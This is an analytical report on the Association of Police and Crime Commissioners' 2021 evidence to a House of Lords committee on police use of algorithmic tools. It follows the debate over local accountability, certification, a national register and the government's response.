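# The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners' evidence to Parliament on police technology

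## Who oversees police technology, and how the inquiry came about

The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) is the national body for the elected officials who oversee the police in England and Wales. Most of them are police and crime commissioners (PCCs), but in some areas a mayor holds the same powers. In 2021 the APCC gave written and oral evidence to the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee (the Lords committee), which was studying new technology in policing and the wider justice system. The inquiry concentrated on algorithmic tools, meaning software that matches, ranks or predicts from data to inform a decision. Examples include live facial recognition, which compares faces on a camera feed with a watchlist and alerts an officer to a possible match, and scores that estimate how likely a suspect is to reoffend.

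The APCC argued that Parliament should set principles and that commissioners should hold chief constables to account locally for applying them. The Lords committee found no clear line of accountability and called for national law, certification and a register. Much of the disagreement is about how far local oversight can be relied on. Parliament created the current system of local oversight in 2011, and the government plans to abolish commissioners in 2028, according to the Institute for Government.

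### Chief constables, commissioners and voters

England and Wales have 43 local police forces. Outside London, the *Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011* places each force under the "direction and control" of its chief constable, a career police officer. The Act also created the police and crime commissioner (PCC), a politician whom local voters elect every four years. According to the APCC's *Police and Crime Commissioner Guidance* (2024), PCCs replaced the old police authorities in 41 forces. In London, the Mayor does the PCC's job for the Metropolitan Police, and the City of London kept its own police authority. Mayors later took over the role in Greater Manchester (2017) and West Yorkshire (May 2021), which left 39 PCCs when the Lords inquiry began.

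A PCC must keep the force efficient and effective, and must hold the chief constable to account for everything they and the force's officers and staff do in their jobs. Section 1 of the Act lists some matters for particular attention, including value for money, equality duties, complaints, engagement with local people and respect for national codes of practice. Technology is not listed, but the general duty covers it, and a tool that treats one ethnic group worse than another would also fall under the equality duties.

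The PCC has three main ways to do this, all set out in *The Policing Protocol Order 2023*, the Home Secretary's statutory code on how these office-holders should work together. One is the police and crime plan, which the PCC issues within the financial year of each election, after consulting the chief constable. It covers the force's objectives, its resources, how the chief constable will report back and how to measure performance. The chief constable must "have regard to" the plan, which means taking it into account but not necessarily obeying it. A PCC who worried about algorithms could use the plan to ask for regular reports on each one the force uses.

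All of a force's funding also goes through the PCC, including the central government grant and the precept, the policing share of local council tax. The PCC sets the budget, and the chief constable manages it from day to day. The PCC also appoints the chief constable and can remove him or her after a set procedure. (In London, the King appoints the head of the Metropolitan Police on the Home Secretary's recommendation.) Under the Protocol, chief constables must not unreasonably withhold information from the PCC, who needs it to oversee the force.

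Voters judge the PCC at the next election. Between elections, a police and crime panel of local councillors and a few independent members scrutinises the PCC. It can call the PCC in to answer questions and demand papers that are not operationally sensitive. The panel can veto the PCC's proposed precept or choice of chief constable by a two-thirds majority, but it can only make recommendations on the police and crime plan. Its remit covers only the PCC, so a chief constable may attend to explain the facts of an operational matter but does not answer to the panel.

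### Operational independence

A PCC may not run the force. Under the Protocol a PCC "must not fetter the operational independence of the police force", and *The Policing Protocol* of 2011, which was in force during the Lords inquiry, contained the same rule. Operational independence means the chief constable, not a politician, decides how the police use their powers and tools in particular cases. This matters because an elected official who could choose whom to investigate could target opponents and spare friends.

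The limits of the rule are much less clear. The 2023 Protocol lists examples of decisions that belong to the chief constable, including whether to deploy officers, whom to investigate, and how to balance competing demands within the PCC's priorities. None of the examples concerns software or data, but the list is only illustrative. The Protocol also notes that no statute defines operational independence, and quotes the police inspectorate's description of it as "fluid and context-driven". In *Greater clarity on operational independence vital to maintain police impartiality*, Jacques (2024) reported that inspectors found law and guidance did not adequately define the boundary, and that some chief constables and PCCs did not understand where their own roles ended. The inspectors were examining political impartiality rather than technology, so their finding applies only indirectly to algorithms.

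Still, this kind of line seems hard to apply to algorithmic tools. The PCC decides whether to spend money on a product. The police make the operational decisions about which suspects to score with it and what to do with the scores. But the product's design settles much of the operational side in advance, when the contract is signed.

### The national bodies

Several national bodies sit above the 43 forces, but none of those described here commands a force. The APCC speaks for PCCs and for mayors with PCC powers. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) coordinates the chief constables, whom the APCC's members oversee. The APCC says that it manages national systems such as the Police National Computer jointly with the NPCC and the Home Office, while individual PCCs approve local spending on technology.

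The best account of who oversaw police technology in 2021 comes from a hearing on 23 November that year, in the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021). Professor Paul Taylor, who had become the police's first chief scientific adviser that May, told the peers that the NPCC had eleven coordination committees responsible for areas of new technology, and beneath them national leads for individual technologies. The adviser and the relevant lead would decide together which scientific standards to promote to forces, but each force still decided whether to adopt them.

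The College of Policing, the professional body for the police, turns law and court rulings into working guidance, called authorised professional practice, and designs national training. In 2021 its role in new technology was limited. David Tucker, its head of crime and criminal justice, said it could train officers on national systems, but forces bought most other technologies locally. He also said the College had to wait for a "moment of maturity" before writing guidance on a fast-changing tool. It was about to publish guidance on live facial recognition in response to the *Bridges* case, in which the Court of Appeal had found gaps in the policy governing one force's use of the technology.

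The Police Digital Service and BlueLight Commercial, a buying organisation for the emergency services, were newer bodies that dealt with supply. Taylor named the Police Digital Service as one of the national structures in which policing had invested. Darryl Preston, the PCC for Cambridgeshire and Peterborough, said policing had "not always been the most intelligent customer" and that the two bodies were a step towards buying nationally. No one at the hearing described either body as approving or rejecting tools on behalf of the 43 forces.

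Baroness Hamwee, who chaired the Lords committee, asked the witnesses for a family tree of all these organisations. Taylor suggested that their structure might be less orderly than a tree.

### An example: a force buys a risk score

In *The rapid deployment of new technologies*, a section of its report, the Justice and Home Affairs Committee explained that Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool had used machine learning to predict how likely a person was to commit a violent or non-violent offence over the next two years.

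The proposal would start with the chief constable. Tucker told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that the chief constable decides whether to procure a tool and is responsible for making sure that it works within acceptable limits and has been properly tested. Tucker did not mention that, under Schedule 2 to the *Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011*, a chief constable may enter into a contract or acquire property only with the PCC's consent. The PCC also controls the budget from which the force pays the supplier. PCCs will vary in how closely they look at a given contract, because each area has its own scheme of financial authorisation. A general consent may well cover a cheap licence without the PCC reading about it.

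Several people and groups can object at this stage but cannot block the purchase. If the force has an ethics committee, usually made up of outsiders, it can advise against the tool. The police and crime panel can summon the PCC and ask why he or she agreed to the purchase, but its veto powers do not cover contracts. The NPCC's national lead can recommend a different standard. Residents can write to the PCC or complain.

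The PCC can stop the purchase by refusing consent. Once the force owns the software, the chief constable decides which suspects to score and how much weight officers give the result. The PCC can still demand figures on errors, raise the matter at a public meeting, or decline to pay for a renewal. The PCC can also dismiss the chief constable, though that would be an extreme response to a dispute about software. Outside the force, the Information Commissioner can enforce data protection law, and a court can rule that the force's use of the tool is unlawful, as happened with facial recognition in *Bridges*. The Home Secretary has reserve powers over forces and PCCs, but *The Policing Protocol Order 2023* confines them to exceptional circumstances, such as a risk to the public or to national security, and one disputed contract would be very unlikely to qualify.

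A chief constable can hire data analysts without the PCC's consent, because Schedule 2 exempts employment contracts. If those analysts write the risk score themselves, there may be no purchase for the PCC to approve. The PCC would still have a general duty to hold the chief constable to account, but could only apply it to the tool after finding out that the tool existed.

The Lords committee wrote, in a passage the Law Gazette quotes, that all 43 forces were free to "individually commission whatever tools they like" or buy them from companies. This slightly overstates their freedom to buy, given the consent rule. But it describes the national position fairly, since a force and its PCC who agreed on a tool didn't need approval from any national body.

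### The inquiry

Either House of Parliament can appoint a select committee of its members to examine a subject. The committee takes written evidence from organisations and individuals, usually in reply to a published list of questions. It also takes oral evidence by questioning witnesses, normally in public, and publishes a transcript. It then reports to its House with recommendations. The government answers in writing, and the House may debate the report. Ministers can reject the recommendations, which have no legal force, but the committee can put facts on the record and oblige ministers to give reasons.

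The Justice and Home Affairs Committee was new when it chose the subject in May 2021. In a later debate, which Parallel Parliament reproduces in *Technology Rules* (2022), Hamwee said the committee was formed in April 2021 and called the technology report its first formal one. The committee held two introductory hearings with academics, the second on 20 July 2021 under the title *Lords to discuss new technologies for law enforcement with experts* (2021).

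Two days later the committee invited written evidence, with a deadline of 5 September. The notice, UK Parliament's *Call for evidence launched on new technologies in law enforcement* (2021), defined the subject broadly as advanced algorithmic tools for discovering, deterring, rehabilitating or punishing people who break the law in England and Wales. The committee asked whether such tools gave reliable results, whether their users understood them, and how the public could learn what forces were buying. It also asked who should be accountable for their use, the question on which the APCC had most to say.

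According to its report, the committee sent its call for evidence to more than 300 potentially interested parties, reviewed 55 written submissions and spoke to 20 witnesses. Members also sat in on a meeting of the West Midlands ethics committee at the invitation of the area's deputy PCC. The legal scholar Marion Oswald advised the committee throughout the inquiry.

The APCC gave both written and oral evidence. It made its written submission jointly with the NPCC and the Police Digital Service, so the commissioners and the chief constables they oversee put their names to the same paper. Preston and Alun Michael, the PCC for South Wales and vice-chair of the APCC, gave its oral evidence at the sixth hearing, on 23 November 2021. The two jointly led the association's work on data and bioethics. They appeared alongside Taylor and Tucker, and the policing minister, Kit Malthouse, followed at the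 seventh hearing.

The Justice and Home Affairs Committee published *Technology rules?* (2022) on 30 March. The government replied on 23 June, according to the publications list for the committee's *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021), and Hamwee sent the Home Secretary two letters about the reply in July. The Lords debated the report on 28 November. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, the minister declined the proposal for a national ethics body with statutory powers, saying it might override local decisions and locally elected officials.

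## The APCC's case: national principles, local accountability

The minister's defence of local decisions was close to the case the APCC had put to the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee a year earlier. The association's joint paper with the NPCC and the Police Digital Service barely appears in the committee's transcript of 23 November 2021. Baroness Hamwee read out one sentence from it, a request for legislation, and Professor Paul Taylor mentioned an example from it of a force in Lancashire using technology to understand the demands on its time. The APCC's reasoning therefore comes from the oral answers of Alun Michael and Darryl Preston (Q83 to Q98).

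### Principles from the centre, decisions in each area

At Q85, Hamwee asked the two commissioners what guidance and support forces needed from government when they bought new tools. Michael mentioned money, then said the most important thing was to set principles nationally, in legislation or guidance, and apply them "very much at the local level". Preston agreed and pointed to the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, which covers undercover work and surveillance. Preston said the Act sets principles and the chief constable makes operational decisions within them.

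That comparison is a little awkward for the APCC, because the Act goes well beyond principles. It specifies who may authorise each kind of surveillance and on what grounds, and an independent national commissioner inspects how the police use these powers.

Michael argued for local decisions because a force using technology has to balance protecting the public and catching offenders against respecting human rights and civil liberties. He thought the PCC and chief constable should work out that balance together. He drew up his own police and crime plan with the chief constable's team, after analysing what the area needed. He rejected the idea that a PCC writes demands on a blank sheet of paper and hands it to the chief constable, calling it a caricature.

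At Q90 Michael added that central direction of all 43 forces would worry him more than the existing arrangement, in which commissioners and chief constables challenged one another. He said forces could still work together, and cited the view of Tom Winsor, then the chief inspector of constabulary, that collaboration could achieve anything a merger could.

The association has kept to this position. Its slides for a digital policing conference in March (APCC, 2026) describe the PCC as the "voice of the public in policing", who scrutinises the force's use of AI, holds the chief constable to account for deploying it responsibly and arranges local governance to keep it ethical.

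### How two commissioners checked their forces

Baroness Chakrabarti asked at Q86 how the police made sure that people, not machines, took decisions about people, as the Home Secretary had promised. Michael drew on the experience of South Wales, which he said was the first force to deploy automatic facial recognition. He said the software only suggested a match, and a person then had to look at it. People also decided whom to put on the watchlist. Michael and his staff scrutinised the force's work, and he and the chief constable referred new deployments of technology to a joint ethics committee, which they had appointed as an independent check.

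Michael said at Q92 that when the force was introducing facial recognition, he and the deputy chief constable had discussed what uses would be acceptable and how to open the system to the public. The force put its camera van on show and invited people to see how it worked. Michael remarked that the courts had taken no interest in any of this, only in whether the use was legal. This is a good argument for having a PCC, because an elected official can tell the police, before anyone has a case to bring, that a lawful tool is still a bad idea.

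Baroness Shackleton asked whether police technology would have regular checks like the MOT, the annual test that most older cars in Britain must pass to stay on the road. Both commissioners said regular checks were essential. When she asked whether they had check-ups in their diaries, "not when a disaster has happened", Michael said yes. His chief executive was responsible for a series of meetings at which the force had to report on particular subjects and answer difficult questions. Some of the questions came from councillors and the public, including through a consultation with young people.

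Preston held a public meeting to question his chief constable, and the two spoke most days. He pressed the chief constable on whether the force held its images and other material lawfully. He could also ask the police inspectorate to examine a subject in detail. An independent panel already helped him examine decisions on stop and search. His force hadn't deployed some of the biometric technologies under discussion, but he expected to use the panel for them in future.

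Both PCCs had working routines, and Michael had used his on one of the most controversial tools in British policing. But these routines were quite unlike an MOT, in which a tester measures a car against fixed standards and can fail it. At the meetings Michael and Preston described, the PCC asked questions and the force supplied the answers. Neither mentioned an error rate that would count as a failure, or a tool that a force had withdrawn after a check. Michael also accepted that practice differed between forces and spoke only for his own area.

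Training was a further gap. If a human check is the main safeguard against a bad match, a PCC needs to know whether officers can carry it out. At Q87 Chakrabarti asked Preston what training officers had to take before using the new tools. He called this an operational question and left it to the other witnesses, though he mentioned a stop and search course he had recently attended. Chakrabarti replied that stop and search was not a new technology and that the law prescribed it heavily. David Tucker of the College of Policing then said there was "very little mandatory training in policing". Computer Weekly's report on the hearing, *Police tech introduced with little scrutiny or training*, made this exchange a main point. Preston was right that a PCC doesn't run training courses, but a PCC can properly ask the chief constable whether officers have had any.

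### Who answers when a tool goes wrong

Baroness Primarolo told the witnesses at Q89 that they had used the word "accountability" a lot without describing a clear line of accountability. She asked who was accountable if someone misused a tool, or if its design was biased from the start.

The witnesses pointed to the usual chain of accountability, in which the chief constable answers to the PCC and the PCC to voters. Tucker divided the chief constable's part into stages, each involving a decision that someone has to answer for. With live facial recognition, for example, the force decides whether to buy the software, in what circumstances to use it, and whether a particular deployment is justified. An officer then decides whether to stop a person the software has flagged.

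Primarolo asked Preston what a resident could do if flawed facial recognition had infringed their rights. Preston said the person could use the police complaints procedure, which is set out in regulations, and then go to court. He said he held the chief constable to account for running the complaints procedure properly. He also mentioned the Information Commissioner, the surveillance camera commissioner and the police inspectorate.

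These routes suit some tools better than others. A person whom officers stop because of a false match knows about the stop and can complain, but a suspect with a wrongly high risk score may never learn that the score exists. The courts can give redress for unlawful treatment, but Michael himself complained that they had looked only at legality and ignored the wider questions he thought crucial.

Primarolo's larger objection was that accountability would be unclear across 43 separate structures when a tool had infringed someone's rights or led to a wrongful prosecution. She put this to Tucker, who said he would "sidestep" it, and then to Michael at Q90. Michael said the lines of accountability were very clear, and that forces also collaborated. Primarolo called collaboration "no substitute for clear lines of accountability". Michael answered that the clear lines were local. He said the Home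 Office played a significant role in systems that every force uses, such as the Police National Computer, but decisions on a force's own tools had to be local.

Primarolo said she was asking only about new advanced algorithms, which different forces were using to different standards. The position seemed "opaque" to her. Michael thought it would look that way only to someone who wanted a single, centrally controlled police force. Primarolo said she didn't want that, only principles on accountability.

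Michael and Primarolo were partly addressing different questions. Michael explained clearly who is responsible within one force. Primarolo wanted to know why a resident of one area should have weaker protection than a resident of another, and who would deal with a fault in a product that several forces had bought. A PCC can't do much about either, because his or her authority stops at the force boundary.

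Primarolo's request for common principles was also half of the APCC's own proposal, which combined national principles with local accountability. In 2021 PCCs had the general law on human rights, equality and data protection, and some guidance, but no common set of principles for algorithmic tools. Michael was therefore defending local accountability before the national principles meant to accompany it existed.

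### Buying tools and knowing whether they work

Lord Blunkett, a former Home Secretary, brought up procurement at Q94. The committee had heard that technology companies in California offered local police free trials of their products. The police could find it hard to drop a product once it was part of their work, even if it turned out not to be valid. Blunkett asked how 43 chief constables and their PCCs could understand what they were buying if nobody at the centre had the capacity to say which tools were valid.

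Michael said that commissioners and chief constables would be very conscious of the danger of getting too close to a supplier, and that constant challenge and careful questioning kept them at a distance. He hesitated to say that the Californian story could never happen in Britain, but thought that people within a force and in other forces would challenge it. Preston put more weight on the new national buying bodies. Tucker said that a better customer would understand the problem it wanted to solve and how the technology was meant to help. If it couldn't test a tool beforehand, it would record a clear baseline so that it could judge the results later.

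This would help a force resist a sales pitch and negotiate a better contract, but it wouldn't show a PCC whether the software works. Taylor had already explained, at Q92, that examining these tools fully would take "a level of resource that we simply do not have". Suppliers were unlikely to fill the gap, because if the police held them responsible for faults, they would want to do so much testing that the product might no longer be worth the investment. As a result, Taylor said, even a well-briefed PCC and chief constable were "only partially informed", because they knew only as much as the testing had covered.

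This was a striking admission from the chief constables' own scientific adviser. Three weeks earlier, the government had assured the Lords that a police science and technology investment board under Taylor demanded "rigorous quality assurance of all proposals" (Parallel Parliament, *Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Bill Debate*, 2021). Both statements could be true, since a board can examine a proposal closely without anyone having tested the product in every condition, but Taylor's evidence makes the assurance sound much weaker.

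The Metropolitan Police Service described similar problems in its own written evidence of September 2021. Suppliers were reluctant to share information they regarded as commercially confidential, realistic test data was hard to obtain, and meaningful tests were expensive. The Met said this was hard even with its expert staff and would be harder for other forces. In South Wales, Computer Weekly noted, the manufacturer NEC had not given the force details of its facial recognition system, so the force could not fully assess the system or pass those details on to Michael.

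At Q96, Lord Ricketts cited reports that OxRec, an Oxford University algorithm for predicting violent reoffending, had a 40% false positive rate, and asked whether such a rate could ever be tolerable. In the usual statistical sense, this means that the tool wrongly flags 40 of every 100 people who would not go on to reoffend violently. Tucker didn't know the case, but said that the acceptable rate depended on the use and was lower where a person's liberty was at stake. Ricketts invited Michael and Preston to comment, and neither did. Time was short, so their silence may not mean much, but a PCC responsible for judging these tools would need a view on what rate is acceptable.

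The APCC could fairly reply that a PCC doesn't need to be a statistician. Politicians oversee hospitals and power stations without testing the equipment themselves. They rely on specialists for that, and make sure that the tests take place and that someone acts on the results. Taylor was trying to build a similar system, with a new science advisory council, more than 400 experts to call on, and a commitment to publish the science and, where possible, the data. This seems to me the most convincing version of the APCC's case, but it makes local accountability depend on good central testing, and Taylor had just said that the resources for full testing did not exist.

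The police have since moved towards central testing. In *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker*, the NPCC, which represents chief constables, announced a centre that would test AI products, offer those that met its standards to all forces, and support a public register of what each force uses. techUK's *Policing Reform and National Police IT Roadmap Update* (2026) summarises a briefing that went further, covering proposed powers for a new National Police Service to mandate technology. If a national body can require a force to use a product, a PCC will have little say over whether to buy it.

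### Bias

Lord Dholakia asked at Q97 how communities that had suffered from police bias could trust tools built on police data. The worry is that arrest records partly reflect where officers chose to look, so software that learns from them may send officers back to the same places and people.

Michael said that the police had to tackle any suggestion of built-in bias "proactively and very positively", whether in technology or an institution. His force had accelerated its work with communities across South Wales after the death of George Floyd and the Black Lives Matter protests. He added that most chief constables and commissioners had spent two days discussing such challenges at a conference the week before. Dholakia then asked about data such as community deprivation, immigration status and police intelligence. Michael replied that it was unacceptable for the police to make predictions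 using data that was biased and misapplied.

Hamwee pointed out that several witnesses had told the committee there was always some bias. Taylor agreed, and said that even a decision to concentrate on burglary takes resources from fraud, which has different offenders. If every tool is biased to some degree, a PCC can't simply reject the biased ones and has to decide how much bias is too much, and for whom. Michael's answer gave no way of deciding that. He said the difficulty was endemic across society and that people rightly expected more of the police because of their powers.

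Tucker had a more practical suggestion. Public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their policies affect different groups, and College guidance called for equality and data protection impact assessments when a force adopted new technology. A PCC could ask to see both assessments before agreeing to a purchase. They would be only as good as the testing behind them, but they would give the PCC something specific to question.

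Dholakia was also worried about whom the police consulted. He said that local police consultation groups had almost disappeared in many parts of the country, and that forces might be relying on their ethics committees instead. Michael agreed that consultation groups were needed, and said that good practice was accelerating "for those of us for whom those principles are important". His answer rather supported Primarolo's point, because good practice elsewhere would depend on whether the local PCC also considered those principles important.

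### Values, rules and the request for a new law

Hamwee turned to the joint written evidence last, at Q98. She read out its request that the government clarify the public's appetite for new technologies and "legislate so that policing has a clearer basis" for its policies and decisions on deployment, and asked Michael to expand on it.

Michael said the law needed to establish values and principles through a "values-based, rather than a rules-based" approach. He argued that the police would apply the values properly if Parliament got them right and required constant scrutiny, but that things would go wrong if it tried to prescribe everything in rules. He recalled the same tension from his work as a minister on company law.

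This approach has considerable merit, because software changes faster than statutes and a law that names one product may not cover its successor. A detailed rule can also encourage a force to do the minimum it requires and think no further. The Metropolitan Police Service had more concrete reasons for opposing a separate law to permit each tool. It argued that early in development nobody may know whether a tool works well enough to justify legislation, and that officers who knew of a threat to someone's life might be unable to use software that could help because Parliament had not yet authorised it. It wanted a code of practice that covered types of technology, such as biometrics or advanced data analysis, and gave forces a common way to decide on new ones.

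Values such as public safety and civil liberties can conflict. Everyone at the hearing supported both, but that doesn't settle who belongs on a watchlist or how many false alarms are too many. Two chief constables could apply the same values in good faith and reach opposite answers. Vague principles also make it harder for a PCC to hold a chief constable to account, because the PCC needs an agreed standard to show that the force has fallen short. Parliament could set some standards without naming a technology. For instance, it could require forces to publish test results before they deploy any algorithmic tool, and that rule would still apply after many changes of software.

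Hamwee then asked whether more legislation was needed, or whether the police should rely on existing law and the principles that judges had developed. Michael replied "I agree with that", without making clear which option he meant. But he added that 25 years as a legislator had taught him that "laws rarely prevent what they forbid", and that much well-intentioned legislation got in the way. He said the values Robert Peel had set down for London's first police force were as relevant as ever.

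This can be reconciled with the written request. Michael may have wanted a short Act that set out principles and left the details to forces, as his first answer suggests, though his second sounds much more like a case for leaving the law alone. The written evidence also came from three organisations, and the chief constables may have been keener on a new law than he was, since they have to defend deployments in court. Taylor, representing the NPCC, did not comment on the point. Hamwee asked for specific examples of how principles were being applied, or should be, and invited the witnesses to send them later.

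The question was still open in February 2026, when the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner (BSCC), a national watchdog, responded to a Home Office consultation on a new legal framework. The BSCC agreed with the APCC's written evidence that the law needed to be clearer. But it wanted the new framework to codify purposes, activities and technologies as well as principles, and warned against relying on self-regulation and voluntary standards to protect human rights.

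## The Lords committee's case, and the government's reply

The Lords committee agreed with the APCC that Parliament should put principles for police technology into law, but it did not think chief constables and PCCs could handle the rest themselves. When peers debated the report on 28 November 2022, Baroness Hamwee recalled hearing a lot about PCCs and chief constables ensuring compliance with human rights. "I heard that as overdefensive", she said, according to Parallel Parliament. She argued that all 43 forces apply the same law, so they could work to common minimum standards and still pick products to suit their own areas.

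Policing Insight reported that the committee urged the government to continue work on a national data ethics body, inspired by the model the West Midlands PCC and West Midlands Police had used for more than three years. Hamwee also admired the West Midlands arrangement, but said only a few other forces had anything like it.

Ministers agreed with the APCC that PCCs should hold forces to account locally, but rejected the national law that the APCC's written evidence had requested. Kit Malthouse, the policing minister, set out most of this view when he gave evidence on 12 January 2022. The government kept to it in its written response in June, as did Lord Sharpe of Epsom, the Home Office minister who answered the November debate.

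### Lines of accountability and the 30 bodies

The report concluded that there was no clear line of accountability for the misuse or failure of technology used to apply the law, and therefore no satisfactory way to get redress. If an officer misuses a tool, the chain of accountability from officer to chief constable to PCC works reasonably well. But a tool can fail even when everyone in the force has followed the rules, and then there may be nobody in that chain who can see the fault.

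Malthouse defended the chain of accountability before the Justice and Home Affairs Committee. He said that if Lancashire Police wanted software to predict who was likely to commit murder, the force might not tell him but would tell its PCC, the "local point of accountability". He didn't say what would oblige the force to tell the PCC.

Lord Hunt of Wirral, a Conservative member of the committee, asked Malthouse whether the buck stopped with him. "The buck for what?" Malthouse replied. He said he could not remove a chief constable and could do nothing about a PCC, who had a separate mandate from the voters. Ministers could legislate or withhold central funding, and he accepted that the public would hold the government responsible in the end.

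Baroness Shackleton told Malthouse the committee had found at least 30 bodies with a role in governing police data and technology, and called the system "byzantine". He agreed that it was a bush and not a tree, though he thought some people would see protection in that. He also questioned the count, which seemed to include the police's scientific adviser and local ethics panels as well as regulators. His objection was fair, since an adviser cannot stop a force from using a bad tool, but a resident with a complaint still has to work out which few of the 30 have any power. Malthouse confirmed that the bodies did not all meet to co-ordinate what they asked of a force.

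The committee wanted the government to appoint a taskforce to write guidance on consistent lines of accountability. Without taking anything away from PCCs, the guidance could have set out where their job ended and who should act when the same product failed in several forces. The APCC's evidence went against the idea, because Alun Michael had insisted that the lines were already clear and local.

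The government used much the same argument to reject the committee's recommendations. Computer Weekly's *Government rejects Lords police tech inquiry recommendations* quotes its response that further central guidance was unnecessary because holding forces to account was the role of PCCs. The committee had asked about consistency across 43 forces, but each PCC oversees only one.

In the November debate Sharpe listed the routes open to someone with a grievance: the inspectorate, the police complaints body, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner. Hamwee said the list confirmed the committee's point about institutional confusion. Sharpe also said that forces should deal with poor performance through their contracts with suppliers. The committee had tried to see a form of contract but could not because of commercial confidentiality. A PCC is better placed than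 a House of Lords committee to see these contracts, and could refuse consent to one until the contract set out who would pay for a fault.

### A law of principles, with regulations beneath it

The committee proposed an Act of Parliament containing general principles, with detailed regulations under the Act to set minimum standards. Ministers could then make regulations for a new technology without a new Act. Non-statutory guidance would cover the rest. A PCC would lose very little and would gain a fixed standard against which to question the chief constable.

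The APCC's evidence supported about half of this proposal, the law setting out principles. Michael was wary of detailed rules, and the regulations would have contained many.

Malthouse doubted that even the Act was necessary. He told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that a "web of legislation" already applied, including the Data Protection Act, the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE), which governs police powers such as search and arrest. He thought it would be hard to design better principles unless Parliament legislated every time a new technology appeared. The committee's two-level design was an answer to this difficulty.

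Baroness Chakrabarti pressed Malthouse on the Police and Criminal Evidence Act (PACE). She said Parliament had put stop and search, arrest and search warrants into statute, and that some of the new powers were far more intrusive. Malthouse replied that much of the older law was itself based on principles. This is true of parts of it, but it is hardly a reason to oppose a similar Act for algorithms.

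He also pointed out that the courts had already tested facial recognition in South Wales. Hamwee replied in the November debate that a case reaches court only if somebody has the determination, emotional energy and money to bring it, and that the judgment is not a systematic evaluation of the technology.

In June 2022 the government said there were "already many safeguards" and rejected new primary legislation. Sharpe repeated in November that the courts had found a legal basis for live facial recognition in common law, within the existing framework of human rights, data protection and equality law.

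The Home Office later reopened the question, at least for facial recognition, by consulting on a new legal framework. This was a considerable change from the position in 2022, although the consultation itself changed no law. In its response of February 2026, the BSCC wanted the framework to start from sophisticated camera systems and to include a legal definition of biometrics covering faces, voices and irises. It also called the regulatory landscape overly complex, four years after Malthouse had cited the merger of two commissioners into one as an example of simplification. Such a law would give PCCs a firmer basis for questions about facial recognition, but it would help them much less with a reoffending score, which a force can calculate from its records without any camera or biometric data.

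### Certification before purchase

Under the committee's plan, a new national body would set minimum scientific standards, certify tools against them and audit how forces used them. It could also temporarily ban a technology. In the debate, Baroness Ludford quoted the report's phrase "evaluate centrally, procure locally". Hamwee compared certification to the BSI kitemark, the British quality mark on many consumer and industrial products. Baroness Primarolo drew a comparison with NICE, the body that assesses medicines for the health service.

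Each force would choose from the certified tools. The chief constable would still have to decide whether each deployment was necessary and proportionate, because certification cannot establish that in advance. The PCC would still control the budget and consent to the contract. PCCs could no longer agree to buy uncertified tools, but they would have independent test results for certified ones, which looks like a good exchange for an office with no data scientists.

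The APCC had not asked for compulsory certification. Its witnesses supported regular checks and national buying, which fitted the scheme's purpose more than its form. Michael feared central direction, so he would probably have disliked a national veto.

Malthouse accepted certification for mature technology. He told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that new speed cameras regularly came to him for approval, and that government scientists at Porton Down were testing other equipment for the police. He wanted chief constables to be free to experiment with early-stage technology. "We have to allow them to fail before we jump on everything", he said. He thought each force's chief constable and PCC should consider whether it was buying well, but he volunteered an example of "pretty poor decision-making", a software system that had given Greater Manchester Police serious trouble. Hamwee said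 she would rather catch such problems at the right point than learn of them by experience.

A failed office system wastes money and time, but if a force experiments with software that helps decide whom officers stop, failure also harms members of the public who haven't agreed to take part. In the November debate, Hunt favoured testing algorithms in a sandbox, a controlled setting separate from real cases. That would let forces experiment while putting fewer people at risk.

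The government argued in its response that certification could "create false confidence and be prohibitively costly", and that moratoriums would delay new equipment. Sharpe added that bad actors might game the tests, and that forces might hide behind a certificate instead of making their own judgement. Hamwee partly conceded the danger, saying that someone at a recent workshop on the report had raised the thalidomide case to show that a producer can use compliance with a poor test as a defence.

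False confidence is a real risk, but a force that relies on a sales pitch also faces it, and has less evidence about the product. Sharpe himself used central testing to reassure the House about bias. He said the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had found almost undetectable bias in the facial recognition algorithm that South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police used. If a minister can rely on that result, it is difficult to see why PCCs should not have similar results for other tools.

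The NPCC has since announced plans for Police.AI, a national testing centre that is much closer to the committee's proposal. But the committee wanted technology to be approved before forces could use it, and a centre that offers tested products does not necessarily stop a force from buying an untested one elsewhere.

The problem remained in the summer of 2026. Professor William Webster, the BSCC, warned that forces were acquiring powerful tools without fully understanding them, according to Police Professional's *Police buying biometric technology 'without understanding it'* (2026). Webster had spoken to such forces or learned of them from others, but he did not indicate how many there were. A 2022 survey by the BSCC's office on surveillance cameras in public spaces had also found no evidence that forces were applying the police's national decision-making model. The survey is too old to be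 evidence about Police.AI, but it undermines the 2022 assurance that existing checks were enough.

### A compulsory register

In 2022 the government was piloting a voluntary recording standard, under which public bodies published information about the algorithmic tools they used. The committee wanted participation to be compulsory for all advanced algorithms used in applying the law that had implications for individuals. The published records would form a register. Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI* reported that the scheme would include penalties for those who refused to comply.

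The register would probably have helped PCCs more than any other recommendation. It would have shown a PCC the tools that a force's own analysts had built, which the consent rule for contracts can miss. It would also have shown which other forces used the same product, so that a PCC could ask them how it had performed. At the January hearing Dr Christophe Prince, the Home Office's director for data and identity, said the department did not centrally hold forces' evaluations of their facial recognition algorithms. A PCC who wanted to compare them would have had to ask each force separately.

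Michael's account of the camera van on public display in South Wales suggests sympathy for openness, but the police chose to display the van, which is different from having to publish a record.

Malthouse supported transparency in principle but resisted making it a legal duty. He said a statute would have to prescribe the form and circumstances of disclosure, and that this could stifle innovation. He also foresaw difficulties with suppliers' proprietary technology. Sharpe told the Lords that transparency was "not optional" but that compulsory rules could turn it into a tick-box exercise. Hamwee asked how the government then proposed to achieve transparency.

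Peers tried again in January 2026 with Amendment 431 to the Crime and Policing Bill, which would have required police forces to complete records under the same standard. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a supporter argued that tools from predictive maps to custody risk assessments too often worked in a "black box", out of sight of the public and its representatives.

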